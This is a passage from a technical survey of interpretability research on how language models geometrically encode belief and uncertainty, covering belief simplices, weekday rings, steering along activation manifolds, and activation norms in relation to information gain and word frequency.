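Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64 numbers per activation to predict the next token, without giving it the states. They ran it on every sequence of up to ten tokens and fitted a linear probe, with an intercept, from the final-layer activations to the correct beliefs. The probe's outputs reproduced the triangle and its fractal pattern. The mean squared error was 0.0004 before the final layer normalization and 0.0003 after it, or a typical error of about 0.02.

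Several controls tested whether a flexible probe could have produced the pattern by itself. A probe fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. The pattern also emerged gradually during training. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs and refitting the probe made all the points collapse to the centre. A point at the centre of a fitted plane can therefore mean either a uniform belief or a failed probe.

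In Mess3, the triangle could also be a by-product of predicting the next token. The probability of each token is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in its state, so the next-token probabilities form the same triangle at 66% of the size. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second network on a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on both. Many of the 36 beliefs in this process lead to identical next-token probabilities. Distances between the decoded points matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The points had to be decoded from the activations of all layers joined together, because no single layer contained the full pattern.

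These experiments show that the activations contain the belief. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses it for Bayesian updates.

### Why radius is not entropy

In the triangle, the radius has an exact meaning. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the corners, each of length 1 and 120 degrees apart. The belief (p₁, p₂, p₃) lies at z = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃, so its radius is the mean resultant length for three directions. Since cos 120° = −½,

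r² = Σ pᵢ² − (p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃).

The probabilities sum to 1, and squaring that sum shows that the bracket equals (1 − Σ pᵢ²)/2. Therefore

r² = (3·Σ pᵢ² − 1)/2.

The sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent draws from the belief give the same state. The squared radius increases linearly with this chance, from 0 at the uniform belief to 1 at certainty.

Entropy is a different function of the same probabilities, −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ. Both measure how concentrated a belief is, and they agree at the extremes, but they can disagree in between:

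| Belief | Sum of squares | Radius | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.773, 0.1135, 0.1135 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The first two beliefs have the same radius but different entropies, while the first and third have the same entropy but different radii. The probability of the most likely state, another common measure of confidence, also differs between the first two. So even when a network represents beliefs perfectly, a researcher can't convert radius into entropy without the angle.

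Some networks may represent entropy as a position along a curve rather than a distance from a centre. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave small transformers a few pairs from a random one-to-one matching of 20 items and asked for the next partner. The correct belief is uniform over the unused partners, and the networks matched it almost exactly. A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), reports that, in these experiments, the main principal component of the vectors that attention passes between tokens held 84 to 90% of their variance and had a correlation with entropy above 0.9. In the matching task, however, entropy depends only on how many pairs came before, so a component that tracked position in the sequence would give the same correlation.

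### The radius changes between layers

The triangle also looks different partway through the network. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained single-layer transformers on versions of Mess3. The activations between the attention block and the feed-forward block formed another fractal, which did not match the correct beliefs.

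In Bayesian updating, each new belief depends on the previous one, but attention processes all the earlier tokens in parallel. It starts from the belief held before any tokens are seen and adds a separate correction for each token, in the direction of that token's corner. If the process moves to each other state with probability x, the correction for a token n places back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ. At x = 0.15, this factor is 0.55 for the previous token and 0.30 for the one before. The feed-forward block then stretches some regions of the result and compresses others to produce the correct beliefs.

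In these networks, the radius after attention resembles accumulated evidence, with older evidence discounted. After the feed-forward block, the radius follows the probability-weighted average. Two of the candidate rules for the weekday ring therefore apply to the same network at different points, so measuring at only one point would give an incomplete answer. The theory matched the intermediate shape closely when a state emitted its own token 20 to 60% of the time, and less well outside that range.

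Longer training does not make the match to the correct beliefs perfect. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on the original process for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The prediction error and the belief probe's error both kept falling. In a single run 100 times as long, the probe's error eventually rose again and then appeared to level off. One explanation is that a transformer of limited size can't represent the exact beliefs and settles on an approximation. Small differences between a measured radius and the theoretical one may therefore be a stable property of the network rather than a sign of unfinished training.

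### From three states to a ring

Three states are a special case because a plane can hold three points that are all equally far apart. For n states, the same arrangement needs n − 1 dimensions, and the squared radius becomes

r² = (n·Σ pᵢ² − 1)/(n − 1).

If a model represented the seven weekdays in six dimensions in this way, an even split between any two days would have a radius of 0.65. On a flat ring, that radius ranges from 0.22 to 0.90 depending on the two days, so the exact link between radius and the sum of squares doesn't hold in the weekday plane.

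*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tested a ring of eight states in more realistic text. Gemma 2 2B wrote the text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated sparse-autoencoder directions. About every 20 tokens, the active direction switched to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. Because Jerpelea could calculate how each direction changed Gemma's token probabilities, Jerpelea could also calculate the correct belief about the active direction at every token.

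A probe recovered these beliefs with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal reader and 12.5% for guessing. Because a least-squares probe shrinks its outputs, this R² means the decoded beliefs lie roughly 0.7 times as far from the average belief as the correct ones. In the first two principal components, the correct beliefs filled a ring-shaped region with the eight states in order at its rim, and the decoded beliefs formed a noisier version of it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) reports preliminary signs of similar belief shapes in the pretrained Gemma 2 9B.

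Jerpelea distinguishes this cloud of beliefs from the arrangement of the eight states, which researchers find by averaging the activations for each state. These averages also formed a ring in the correct order, but the ring was partly an artefact. Just after the state changes, the activation still reflects the previous state, which is always a neighbour. This pulls each state's average towards those of its neighbours and can produce a ring even if the model has none.

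When Jerpelea used only text from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the top two principal components. A weaker ring remained in another plane, where it explained 38% of the variance among the averages. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The model had therefore learned the ring, but in the plane of the top two components, distance from the centre partly reflected how much of the previous state was mixed into each average.

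## Prompts that state uncertainty

Researchers can prompt a pretrained model with text that states the degree of uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues did this for weekdays to test whether uncertainty shortens the radius or moves the activation along the ring.

### The prompts and the measurement

Each prompt names two days and gives each an adverb of frequency, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." There are five levels of confidence: always A and never B, usually A and sometimes B, sometimes A and sometimes B, and the first two with the days swapped. There are 21 pairs of different weekdays, with seven pairs at each distance of one, two or three days. Gupta and colleagues combined the confidence levels and pairs with both naming orders and 32 sentence endings about scheduled events, for a total of 5 × 21 × 2 × 32 = 6,720 prompts.

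They ran the prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the layer 28 activation at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. The activation at the first weekday can't contain anything about the second, which the model has not processed yet. But in the web excerpts that Gupta and colleagues also studied, the ring at tokens after the weekday was only about a tenth of its size at the weekday. A radius at the full stop therefore also depends on how much weekday information the model has carried forward.

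To locate an activation, let z be its position in the weekday plane and g(u) the point of the fitted ring at position u, both measured from the centre. As u increases, g(u) goes once around the week. Gupta and colleagues choose the u whose spoke is most closely aligned with z and calculate

r = z·s(u) / ‖g(u)‖, where s(u) = g(u)/‖g(u)‖.

The dot product measures how far the activation lies along that spoke. In a flat plane, the best-aligned spoke points exactly at the activation, so this measure is the normalised radius r/R(θ). Choosing the nearest point on the ring instead would work badly near the centre, where many points are almost equally near.

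A second coordinate compares the activation's position around the ring with the two named days:

w = (u − u_A) / (u_B − u_A).

The angular position w is 0 on day A's spoke, 1 on day B's spoke and 0.5 halfway along the arc between them. If doubt moves the activation along the ring, w should change gradually while the radius r stays constant. If doubt only weakens the representation of one day, w should stay near 0 or 1 while r falls.

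### A similar fall at every distance

The activations moved inwards as the prompts weighted the two days more equally. At an even split, the mean radius was 21 to 27% smaller than in the "always" and "never" prompts. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43. The activations stayed near the spokes of the two named days instead of filling the arc between them. When the prompt favoured the other named day, 76 to 95% of the activations lay near that day's spoke, and they moved outwards again as the preference grew stronger.

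Probability-weighted averaging predicts something different. An even split should place the activation at the midpoint angle, with a fall in radius that depends heavily on the distance between the days:

| Days apart | Fall predicted by averaging | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 21 to 27% |
| 2 | 38% | 23% |
| 3 | 78% | 21 to 27% |

The measured fall is at least twice the prediction for neighbouring days and about a third of the prediction for days three apart. A uniform reduction in the strength of one day fits these numbers much better, since we would not expect it to depend on which other day the prompt mentions.

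Noise could hide a larger fall in radius, because scatter increases the average radius of points near the centre. But if the model were averaging the two named days, the noisy points would gather around the midpoint angle or, very near the centre, spread out in all directions. When the days were two or three apart, the points instead formed two clusters near the named days.

Gupta and colleagues also report that angles were on average about 0.2 days from the nearest spoke, both at full confidence and at an even split. Random angles would average 0.25 days from the nearest of seven spokes, so 0.2 would be weak evidence of clustering if the nearest spoke could be any of the seven. It would be much stronger evidence if the nearest spoke could only be one of the two named days and those days are two or three days apart. The visible clusters are therefore better evidence than this average.

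It isn't clear what determines the choice between the two spokes when the two days are equally likely. It may be the order in which the sentence names the days, since the adverbs no longer distinguish them.

### How a mean can invent a belief

The two clusters would be easy to miss in a plot of averages, since activations split evenly between Monday's and Wednesday's spokes have their mean at Tuesday's angle. A series of such means plotted in order of confidence can be even more misleading, because it can seem to show a belief sliding gradually from Monday to Wednesday even though every activation is on one spoke or the other. If 85% of the activations are on Monday's spoke and 15% on Wednesday's, the mean lies 10 degrees from Monday. With equal shares it lies 51 degrees from Monday, and with the shares reversed it lies 10 degrees from Wednesday.

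Gupta and colleagues avoided this by separating the activations into two groups before averaging. This has the opposite risk, because cutting one broad cloud in half also produces two means. If a single cloud centred on the midpoint had a normal spread of 20 degrees, the means of its halves would lie 16 degrees to either side. The spokes of neighbouring days are only about 26 degrees from their midpoint, so those means could be mistaken for the means of two noisy clusters. In the experiment, the clusters for neighbouring days did not separate cleanly. The evidence against an intermediate angle therefore comes from the pairs two and three days apart, where the individual points show the gap.

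### Other ways of wording the doubt

The adverbs in the main prompts describe frequency, which is different from uncertainty. Someone whose flight sometimes leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday may know the timetable perfectly. Both days are then correct, and a smaller radius could mean that each is only part of the answer. Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with five more sets of wording, some of which express doubt more directly:

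| Wording | Most confident | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Either/or | "X and not Y" | "X or equally Y" |
| Certainty | "Certainly X, not Y" | "Perhaps X, perhaps Y" |
| Frequency | "Invariably on X, scarcely on Y" | "Occasionally on X, occasionally on Y" |
| Odds | "Nine in ten on X, one in ten on Y" | "One in two on X, one in two on Y" |
| Percentages | "Ninety percent X, ten percent Y" | "Fifty percent X, fifty percent Y" |

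The prompt sets used the same 21 weekday pairs in both naming orders, with twelve endings in the first, second and third person. Within each set, the confidence phrases had the same number of tokens at every confidence level, so the weekdays stayed in the same positions. All five sets produced two clusters for days two or three apart, and the radii shrank as the stated uncertainty grew.

The typical radius was smaller in the sets of prompts that used odds or percentages than in those that used words. A radius of 0.4 could therefore correspond to an even split in one wording and a clear preference in another. In the main prompts for days two apart, even complete commitment gave a radius of only 0.56. A researcher who took a radius of 1 to mean certainty would therefore misread a sentence with "always" and "never" as doubtful.

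The wording also changes with the confidence. "Sometimes" may shrink the whole weekday ring compared with "always", however many candidate days there are. A useful control would be a sentence with the same adverb and only one day, such as "Sometimes on Monday, her flight leaves." If its radius were also about a quarter smaller than with "always", the second day would not have caused the drop.

The effect's small size also limits its practical use. An even split shortens the radius by 0.13 ring radii for days two apart, which is less than the scatter of weekday activations in natural text, even after matched subtraction. This comparison is rough because the scatter was measured at the weekday token and the shortening at the full stop. Still, it suggests that stated confidence can shift the average activation over thousands of prompts without being readable from a single activation.

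### Whose confidence?

The prompts vary the confidence that a sentence expresses. Gupta and colleagues did not compare the radius with the model's own uncertainty, which is a separate quantity. The full stop is also a poor place to measure that uncertainty. In the simpler weekday sentences they used for other tests, the seven day names together received only about 2% of the next-token probability at that position, so the model's output there gives little evidence of which day it would predict.

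A model's confidence may not be a single quantity. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the confidence Gemma 3 27B states in words is partly independent of a calibrated confidence score. Linear probes just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in the calibrated score. Probes at the end of the question, before the answer options appeared, explained almost none of either. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence and the likelihood of being correct lie along perpendicular directions. Both studies show that a model can represent confidence along linear directions, though neither concerns a ring. If the weekday radius reflects doubt, it may be only one of several places where that information appears.

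The result also comes from one concept, weekdays, in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Gupta and colleagues used Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL in some other experiments, but not with the uncertainty prompts. They point out that weekdays, being discrete, may be more likely than a continuous concept such as colour to form separate clusters.

### A case where averaging fits better

Other representations do seem to move through the middle. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes an instruction-tuned model that reads statements typical of one of three personas. The paper builds a vector for each persona from separate statements and fits each activation as a weighted sum of the three vectors, with weights that add up to 1. The correct persona's weight rises from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 after 128, as the activation moves from the centre of the triangle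 formed by the three vectors almost to that persona's corner. If the corners are equally far apart and at distance 1 from the centre, the radius rises from 0 to about 0.93.

This matches an averaged belief, but the starting point is ambiguous. Because the weights must add up to 1, an activation with no information about personas could also land near the centre. The paper had no exact Bayesian belief to compare with, and it describes this evidence as qualitative. A stricter test, suggested by Levinson, is whether position inside such a triangle predicts anything beyond what the triangle's individual sparse-autoencoder features predict. Levinson's preliminary evidence from Gemma 2 9B consists of 13 candidate clusters.

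The persona prompts also differ from the weekday prompts in how they create uncertainty. In the persona prompts, the model has to infer the persona from a series of statements and can shift its belief a little after each one. "Perhaps Monday, perhaps Wednesday" names two candidates and gives no evidence for anything between them. Both results can be correct if models represent inferred beliefs and stated alternatives differently, but no experiment has yet compared the two within one model and one concept.

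### Beliefs about a series of numbers

A model's uncertainty is easier to measure when its next token is a number. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for each of these numbers, so its next-token probabilities show the distribution it expects. These probabilities were nearly uniform at first, but after about 100 numbers they closely matched the distribution that had generated the list, in both mean and standard deviation.

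Sarfati and colleagues then collected activations for different distributions. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the spread at 100, the activations formed a smooth, strongly curved band. When they kept the mean at 500 and varied the spread, and so the uncertainty, from 20 to 200, the activations formed a second curved band at right angles to the first. Activations from other Llama models and from models in the LFM and OLMo families formed similar shapes.

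The two curves do not combine by simple addition. Sarfati and colleagues added the displacement for a new mean, taken from one curve, to the displacement for a new spread, taken from the other, and the sum did not match the real activations for that combination. The arrangement could still be polar, since the displacement for a given change of radius would then also depend on the angle. But the displacement measured for a change in uncertainty at one value of a concept may not hold at other values.

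They also changed the distribution partway through a list. The first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest had a mean of 700, both with a spread of 100. The mean of the model's output quickly moved to the new value, but the spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. An observer who assumed that a single distribution had produced the whole list would adapt far more slowly, expecting a mean of 336 and a spread of 152 after 100 of the new numbers. The model behaved more like an observer who had detected a change and become temporarily less certain. After several switches back and forth, the model adapted faster and its activations took a more direct path between the two regions.

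### Steering across the bend

Sarfati and colleagues used the curve for the mean to test activations that lie inside a bend. They moved last-layer activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line, halfway towards the average activation for a mean of 700. The output had a mean near 500, as intended, but its spread was much larger than 100. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the mean changed and the spread stayed close to 100.

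A mixture of the two distributions does not explain the large spread, because averaging activations at the last layer does not average probabilities. If we ignore the final layer normalization, it averages the logits. The logarithm of a normal distribution is a parabola, and the average of two parabolas of equal width is another of the same width, centred halfway between them. A model whose logits followed these parabolas exactly would therefore produce a mean of 500 with a spread of 100, even on the straight path. An equal mixture would have the same mean but a spread of √(100² + 200²) = 224. The spread beyond 100 must come from the final normalization or from the way the model's real logits differ from these parabolas, for example far from the mean.

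The experiment shows that a point inside the bend can produce a less certain output than a point on the curve, even when both give the same mean, but it does not show that distance from a centre encodes uncertainty. The curve from 300 to 700 is open and has no natural centre, and the model has a separate curve for the spread. The researchers constructed the midpoint activation, and an artificial activation can disturb the output without having a meaning of its own. Sarfati and colleagues limit their conclusions to numerical prompts.

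Steering results for cyclic concepts are also mixed. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found that a straight path through the weekday ring makes probability jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes gives unrelated tokens more probability than any day. For months, however, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) found a shorter route from July to September that gave more natural outputs than the fitted ring. That route stayed near real activations, while the ring's arc crossed a region with few of them. Whether a region contains real activations may therefore matter more than whether it lies inside the ring. In the weekday experiment, real activations occupied the inner parts of the spokes but little of the space between them.

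### Radius and measured entropy

No study seems to have compared the radius in a concept's plane directly with the entropy of the model's output. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) examines curvature rather than radius. The closest comparison is in *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which measures the rank correlation between the norm of the whole activation in the last quarter of the layers and the entropy of the final output. The correlation was between 0.63 and 0.67 in three Qwen3 models and 0.52 in Llama 3 8B.

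These correlations are positive, so activations with larger norms go with less certain predictions. But in the weekday experiment, greater stated uncertainty went with a smaller radius. These findings are compatible because the weekday plane contributes only a small part of the activation's full norm. Zhang and colleagues show that the squared norm is approximately the sum of the active features' squared strengths if a sparse autoencoder's dictionary vectors are nearly perpendicular and reconstruct the activation well, so the norm can grow while one feature weakens.

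Zhang and colleagues interpret a large norm as a sign of intense reasoning, because the norm was also larger when the models wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly. Entropy neurons could also explain the large norm, since they flatten the output probabilities by increasing it. The correlation alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A direct test of the weekday radius would require prompts that lead the model to name a day. Calendar questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" do this. In the prompts Gupta and colleagues tested, the seven day names receive about 74% of the probability at the answer position. Researchers could add doubt about the starting day and record the radius and the seven probabilities in the same run.

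## Natural text, feature presence, token frequency and sentence depth

Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" set the amount of doubt in advance. Researchers can't control this in ordinary text, so they can only look for properties that correlate with a radius or norm. They have mainly studied whether a concept is present, how common a word is, and how deep a word is in its sentence's syntax tree. Some of their results appear to contradict each other only because the studies measure different radii or norms.

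### The cone behind the weekday ring

In the cluster plots of Engels and colleagues, the radius of the weekday ring also reflects the first principal component, which they call the "intensity" direction. They therefore suggest thinking of the shape as a cone in which height along the axis is intensity, direction around the axis is the day, and the radius grows with height.

They base this description on the plots, but the arithmetic of a sparse autoencoder accounts for much of it. To rebuild an activation from one cluster, they added up the cluster's dictionary vectors, each multiplied by a weight aⱼ that is zero or positive. Suppose that all these vectors have the same component c along the axis, and that within the plane vector j has length ρ and points at the angle αⱼ. The rebuilt activation then has

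height = c·Σ aⱼ and radius = ρ·‖Σ aⱼ·u(αⱼ)‖.

The height measures the total weight. If the active vectors all point towards roughly the same day, the radius is close to ρ times that weight, so height and radius rise together.

Vectors added with non-negative weights always fill a cone with its tip at zero. The cone therefore comes partly from the method, since any cluster whose vectors lean the same way will produce one. The model contributes the variation in total weight from text to text, which must be large for the height to become the first component. If the total weight is spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the height varies more than either axis of the ring only when c is more than √2 times ρ.

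Without the first component, a weak activation of Tuesday alone can again look the same as a full-strength mixture of days. The Tuesday vector with a weight of 0.75, and the Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday vectors with a weight of one third each, both give Tuesday's angle and a radius of 0.75ρ. Only their heights differ, at 0.75c and c. The radius depends on both how strongly the cluster responds and how close the active vectors are in angle, and the two can't be separated without the height.

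The difference between a cylinder and a cone also matters for Engels and colleagues' definition of a multi-dimensional feature. They call a feature reducible if, for example, some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently. On a cylinder, height and position on the ring would be independent, so intensity would count as a separate feature. On a cone, the radius grows with height, and the complete feature has three dimensions. Their numerical test for independence could detect this difference in the plane of the first two components. But to rank the clusters, they averaged each test's scores over up to four planes, which hides the shape. The weekday cluster ranked ninth among GPT-2's 1,000 clusters on a score that combined the tests.

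In Mistral, intensity also depends on the rest of the activation, because Engels and colleagues rescaled every activation to a norm of 64 before passing it to the autoencoder. The height of Mistral's cone therefore reflects the weekday component's share of the activation's norm, not its raw length.

### Inputs that the cluster plots leave out

Engels and colleagues skipped any input for which every weight in the cluster was zero, which would have landed exactly on the tip of the cone. The plots therefore contain no points for texts in which the autoencoder detects no weekday. This fits their definition of a feature, which covers only the inputs on which the feature is active.

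The filter probably also removes weakly represented weekdays. The training objective for Mistral's autoencoders penalised the square root of each weight. A weight of 0.01 therefore receives a tenth of the penalty of a weight of 1 but contributes only a hundredth as much to the reconstruction, so training tends to push small weights to zero. A gap between the tip and the nearest points could come from this penalty rather than from a threshold inside the model.

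Restoring the skipped inputs wouldn't solve the problem. The autoencoder replaces negative values with zero, so these inputs would all be at exactly zero even where the model's own activations differ. A researcher has to project complete activations to learn whether text without a weekday has a small radius.

### The ring at later tokens

Gupta and colleagues used their web excerpts to follow the weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B across layers and across the tokens after the weekday. The day could be decoded almost perfectly at the weekday token from the earliest layers on, but decoding fell to near chance at later tokens, apart from a few scattered layers. They tried decoding from both the weekday token's plane and a new plane fitted at each position, so a simple move to another plane is unlikely to explain the drop.

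The layer 28 ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size after the weekday token, so its size depends mainly on whether the current token names a day. Later tokens can still get the day by attending to the weekday token, so the model doesn't need to copy it forward. A small radius at "meeting" in "on Monday the meeting" would therefore be poor evidence that the sentence is unrelated to Monday.

The ring's radius is the distance of the averages from the centre, and it can change far more than the radius of a typical activation. If the scatter at later tokens stayed at 0.65 times the original ring radius while the ring shrank by 90%, the root-mean-square radius of individual activations would fall by only 45%, from 1.19 to 0.66 times the original ring radius. A researcher who averaged individual radii would therefore miss about half of the shrinkage.

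It is unclear how this fits with the uncertainty prompts, where activations at the full stop had normalised radii of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Those prompts are entirely about choosing a day, so they may keep much more weekday information active than web text does. Alternatively, the reference ring may have been smaller.

As controls, Gupta and colleagues also projected excerpts of the same length that end in other capitalised words. They show these as grey points in the weekday plane but do not report the points' typical radius. Even with that figure, the scatter in natural text would limit how well radius could separate weekdays from other words. Under favourable assumptions, the other words would be centred on the middle of the ring, with the same scatter as the weekdays and a normal distribution along each axis. A cut-off at 0.8 ring radii would then misclassify 22% of the other words and 24%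 of the weekdays.

This estimate could be too optimistic. "March" and "Easter" appear in many of the same contexts as weekdays and may not lie where surnames do. A useful test would measure the radii of such groups separately. It would also measure the shared direction outside the plane, which may indicate feature presence better than the radius does.

### Information gain in word vectors

Research on token frequency began with word embeddings. Researchers noticed years ago that words with specific meanings tend to have long vectors, while words such as "the" have short ones. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, derived a formula for this pattern that applies to the whole vector.

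Their measure of a word's informativeness is how much the word changes the odds of its neighbours. Let p(w′) be the overall frequency of word w′ and p(w′|w) its frequency near the word w. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions,

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w)·log(p(w′|w)/p(w′)).

The information gain of a word w is zero if the words around it are a typical sample of the language. Suppose a language had only two possible neighbours, each making up half of all text. A word that appeared equally often with both would have a gain of 0, and one that appeared with them 90% and 10% of the time would have a gain of 0.37. In the 17-million-token Wikipedia sample that Oyama and colleagues used, "the" has a gain of 0.04 and "stenella", a genus of dolphins, has a gain of 10.24.

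The derivation has four steps:

1. The embedding model, skip-gram with negative sampling, learns a vector u for each word and a second vector v for the same word in the role of a neighbour. Training consists of telling real neighbours from randomly drawn words. A perfectly trained model satisfies p(w′|w) = ν·q(w′)·exp(u_w·v_w′), where q is the distribution of the random words and ν is the number drawn for each real neighbour.
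2. This formula belongs to the exponential family of distributions. For two members of the family with nearby vectors u₁ and u₂, twice the divergence is approximately (u₁ − u₂)ᵀG(u₁ − u₂), where G is the covariance matrix of the neighbour vectors.
3. The overall word distribution also corresponds to a vector, which lies close to the frequency-weighted mean ū of all the word vectors.
4. Putting u_w and ū into the second step gives 2·KL(w) ≈ (u_w − ū)ᵀG(u_w − ū).

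The right-hand side is a squared distance from a centre, after G has rescaled the axes. So the theory describes a radius in the full space, although the paper's title refers to a norm. The raw norm can approximate this radius if the mean vector is short and G scales most directions about equally. Among the 1,820 words that occurred more than 1,000 times, a linear fit between the raw squared norm and the information gain had an R² of 0.831. For two other measures of information, the entropy of a word's neighbours and the logarithm of its frequency, R² was only about 0.4.

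The formula also suggests that, for such vectors, the squared radius in a plane of the rescaled space would be the part of the information gain carried by that plane's two directions. This is because squared lengths in perpendicular directions add up to the total. In a weekday plane, the squared radius would measure how far a word shifts the odds of neighbours with a weekly pattern. That is close to the co-occurrence account of Karkada and colleagues, in which a name's own frequency cancels out and its degree of seasonality remains.

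### Controls for word frequency

Rare words can have a high measured information gain simply because their samples are small. Oyama and colleagues counted ten neighbours on each side, so a word that occurs ten times has only about 200 neighbours. A sample of 200 can't resemble the distribution of a vocabulary of 254,000 words, even if the word has no preference for any context.

To estimate this error, they randomly shuffled all the words of the corpus, which destroys every real association but keeps the word frequencies. Any information gain that remains is sampling error, so they averaged it over ten shuffles and subtracted the average from the original value. Retraining the embeddings on shuffled text would have taken too much computation, so for the squared norm they instead grouped words of similar frequency and subtracted the value at the group's third percentile.

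Correcting for frequency made the norm better at identifying informative words, so frequency alone does not explain the link between norm and informativeness. A randomly chosen proper noun had a larger squared norm than a randomly chosen verb 66% of the time before the correction and 84% after it.

A second test used pairs such as "cat" and "munchkin", a breed of cat, in which the more general word should be less informative. Oyama and colleagues split the pairs by whether the general or the specific word was more common. Always choosing the more common word as the general one would be 100% accurate on the first half and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. The uncorrected norm showed a fairly similar pattern, with accuracies of 94% and 25%. After the correction, the accuracies were 76% and 62%.

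These results support a link between norm and informativeness that frequency alone does not explain, but the link requires thorough training. When Oyama and colleagues trained on a full copy of Wikipedia for 10 passes rather than 100, the linear relation disappeared, and words with fewer than 100 occurrences had shorter vectors instead of longer ones. The sign of a correlation between norm and frequency can therefore depend on how long the model is trained.

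### From word vectors to activations

The derivation also applies to language models because the softmax function produces an exponential family there too. The activation that is multiplied by the unembedding matrix replaces u_w, and the model's prediction at that position replaces the word's neighbours. The information gain is then the divergence between this prediction and the average prediction.

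Oyama and colleagues tested this on 2,000 sentences. They took the centre to be the activation whose prediction was closest to the average. The table shows how much of the variance in information gain the squared distance from this centre explains, with and without the rescaling the theory requires. BERT and RoBERTa are older transformers that predict missing words from the text on both sides.

| Model | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
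|---|---|---|
| BERT | 18% | 0.3% |
| RoBERTa | 56% | 20% |
| GPT-2 | 5% | 43% |
| Llama 2 | 11% | 13% |

The fit is much weaker than the 83% for word embeddings, and rescaling makes it worse in two of the four models. Oyama and colleagues still conclude that an approximate linear relation holds overall, partly because the cosine similarity between the two quantities is between 0.81 and 0.98. But cosine similarity tends to be high for lists of positive numbers, even unrelated ones. Two unrelated lists whose values vary by about 30% around their means would score 0.92.

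Layer normalization may help explain the weak fit. In GPT-2 and Llama 2, the norm can vary only a little after the final normalization, so the distance from a centre depends mostly on direction.

Zhang and colleagues found a positive correlation between norm and entropy. This theory suggests that longer vectors go with lower entropy, since a prediction far from the average one is usually concentrated on a few tokens. Both can be true, because Zhang and colleagues measured norms before the final normalization and the theory concerns vectors after it.

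### Conflicting signs for frequency

Two 2021 findings about word frequency in BERT seem to conflict, but *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) shows how they can both hold. Liang and colleagues found that more frequent words have smaller norms, and Zhou and colleagues found that the activations of more frequent words need a larger sphere to enclose them.

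They collected all the activations of each token at a given layer and used a standard identity:

average of ‖h‖² = ‖average of h‖² + variance.

The left side describes the size of a typical activation, the first term on the right the size of the token's average activation, and the variance its spread across contexts. Two tokens in the sixth layer of BERT show how different these can be:

| Token | Average squared norm | Squared norm of the average | Variance |
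|---|---|---|---|
| "once" | 494 | 240 | 254 |
| "winked" | 486 | 405 | 81 |

Individual activations of the two tokens have almost the same length. But "once" appears in such varied contexts that its activations point in many directions and partly cancel, so its average is much shorter.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira computed these quantities for about 24,000 tokens in 739,106 sentences from books. In BERT's sixth layer, the average squared norm hardly changed as token frequency increased, while the squared norm of the average fell and the variance rose. They saw similar trends in other layers and models. A researcher could therefore report a flat, negative or positive relation with frequency, depending on the quantity measured.

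The trade-off is strongest where normalization fixes the total. BERT and RoBERTa normalize the activation at the end of each layer, so the total is nearly constant and any increase in variance must shorten the average. In the middle layer of the large RoBERTa model, the variance fell by 1.008 for each unit increase in the squared norm of the average, with an R² of 0.999. GPT-2 normalizes only the copy of the activation that each block reads. In GPT-2, the slope was never steeper than about −0.2, and R² did not exceed about 0.5.

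All these quantities describe whole activations measured from zero, in models with at most 355 million parameters. The identity also holds within a plane, but the trade-off between scatter and the length of the average doesn't necessarily. Normalization fixes the norm of the whole activation but not how much of it lies in the plane, so a weekday that appears in varied contexts can have more scatter in the plane without a shorter average there.

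A projection can still preserve some of the pattern. When Yamagiwa and Shimodaira plotted the principal components of BERT's sixth layer, tokens near zero had widely spread activations and tokens further out had tightly clustered ones. Since common tokens tend to have averages nearer zero, distance from zero in such a plot can partly reflect token frequency. A ring drawn through class averages needs particular caution, because an average can move towards zero while the individual activations keep their length.

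We would learn little from comparing the seven average weekday radii with the frequencies of the seven names. With only seven points, unrelated quantities have a correlation stronger than 0.75, positive or negative, about once in twenty cases. Months and larger families of names would give a better test if the centre weights each name equally, because a sample mean shifts towards the most common name.

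### Depth as a squared norm

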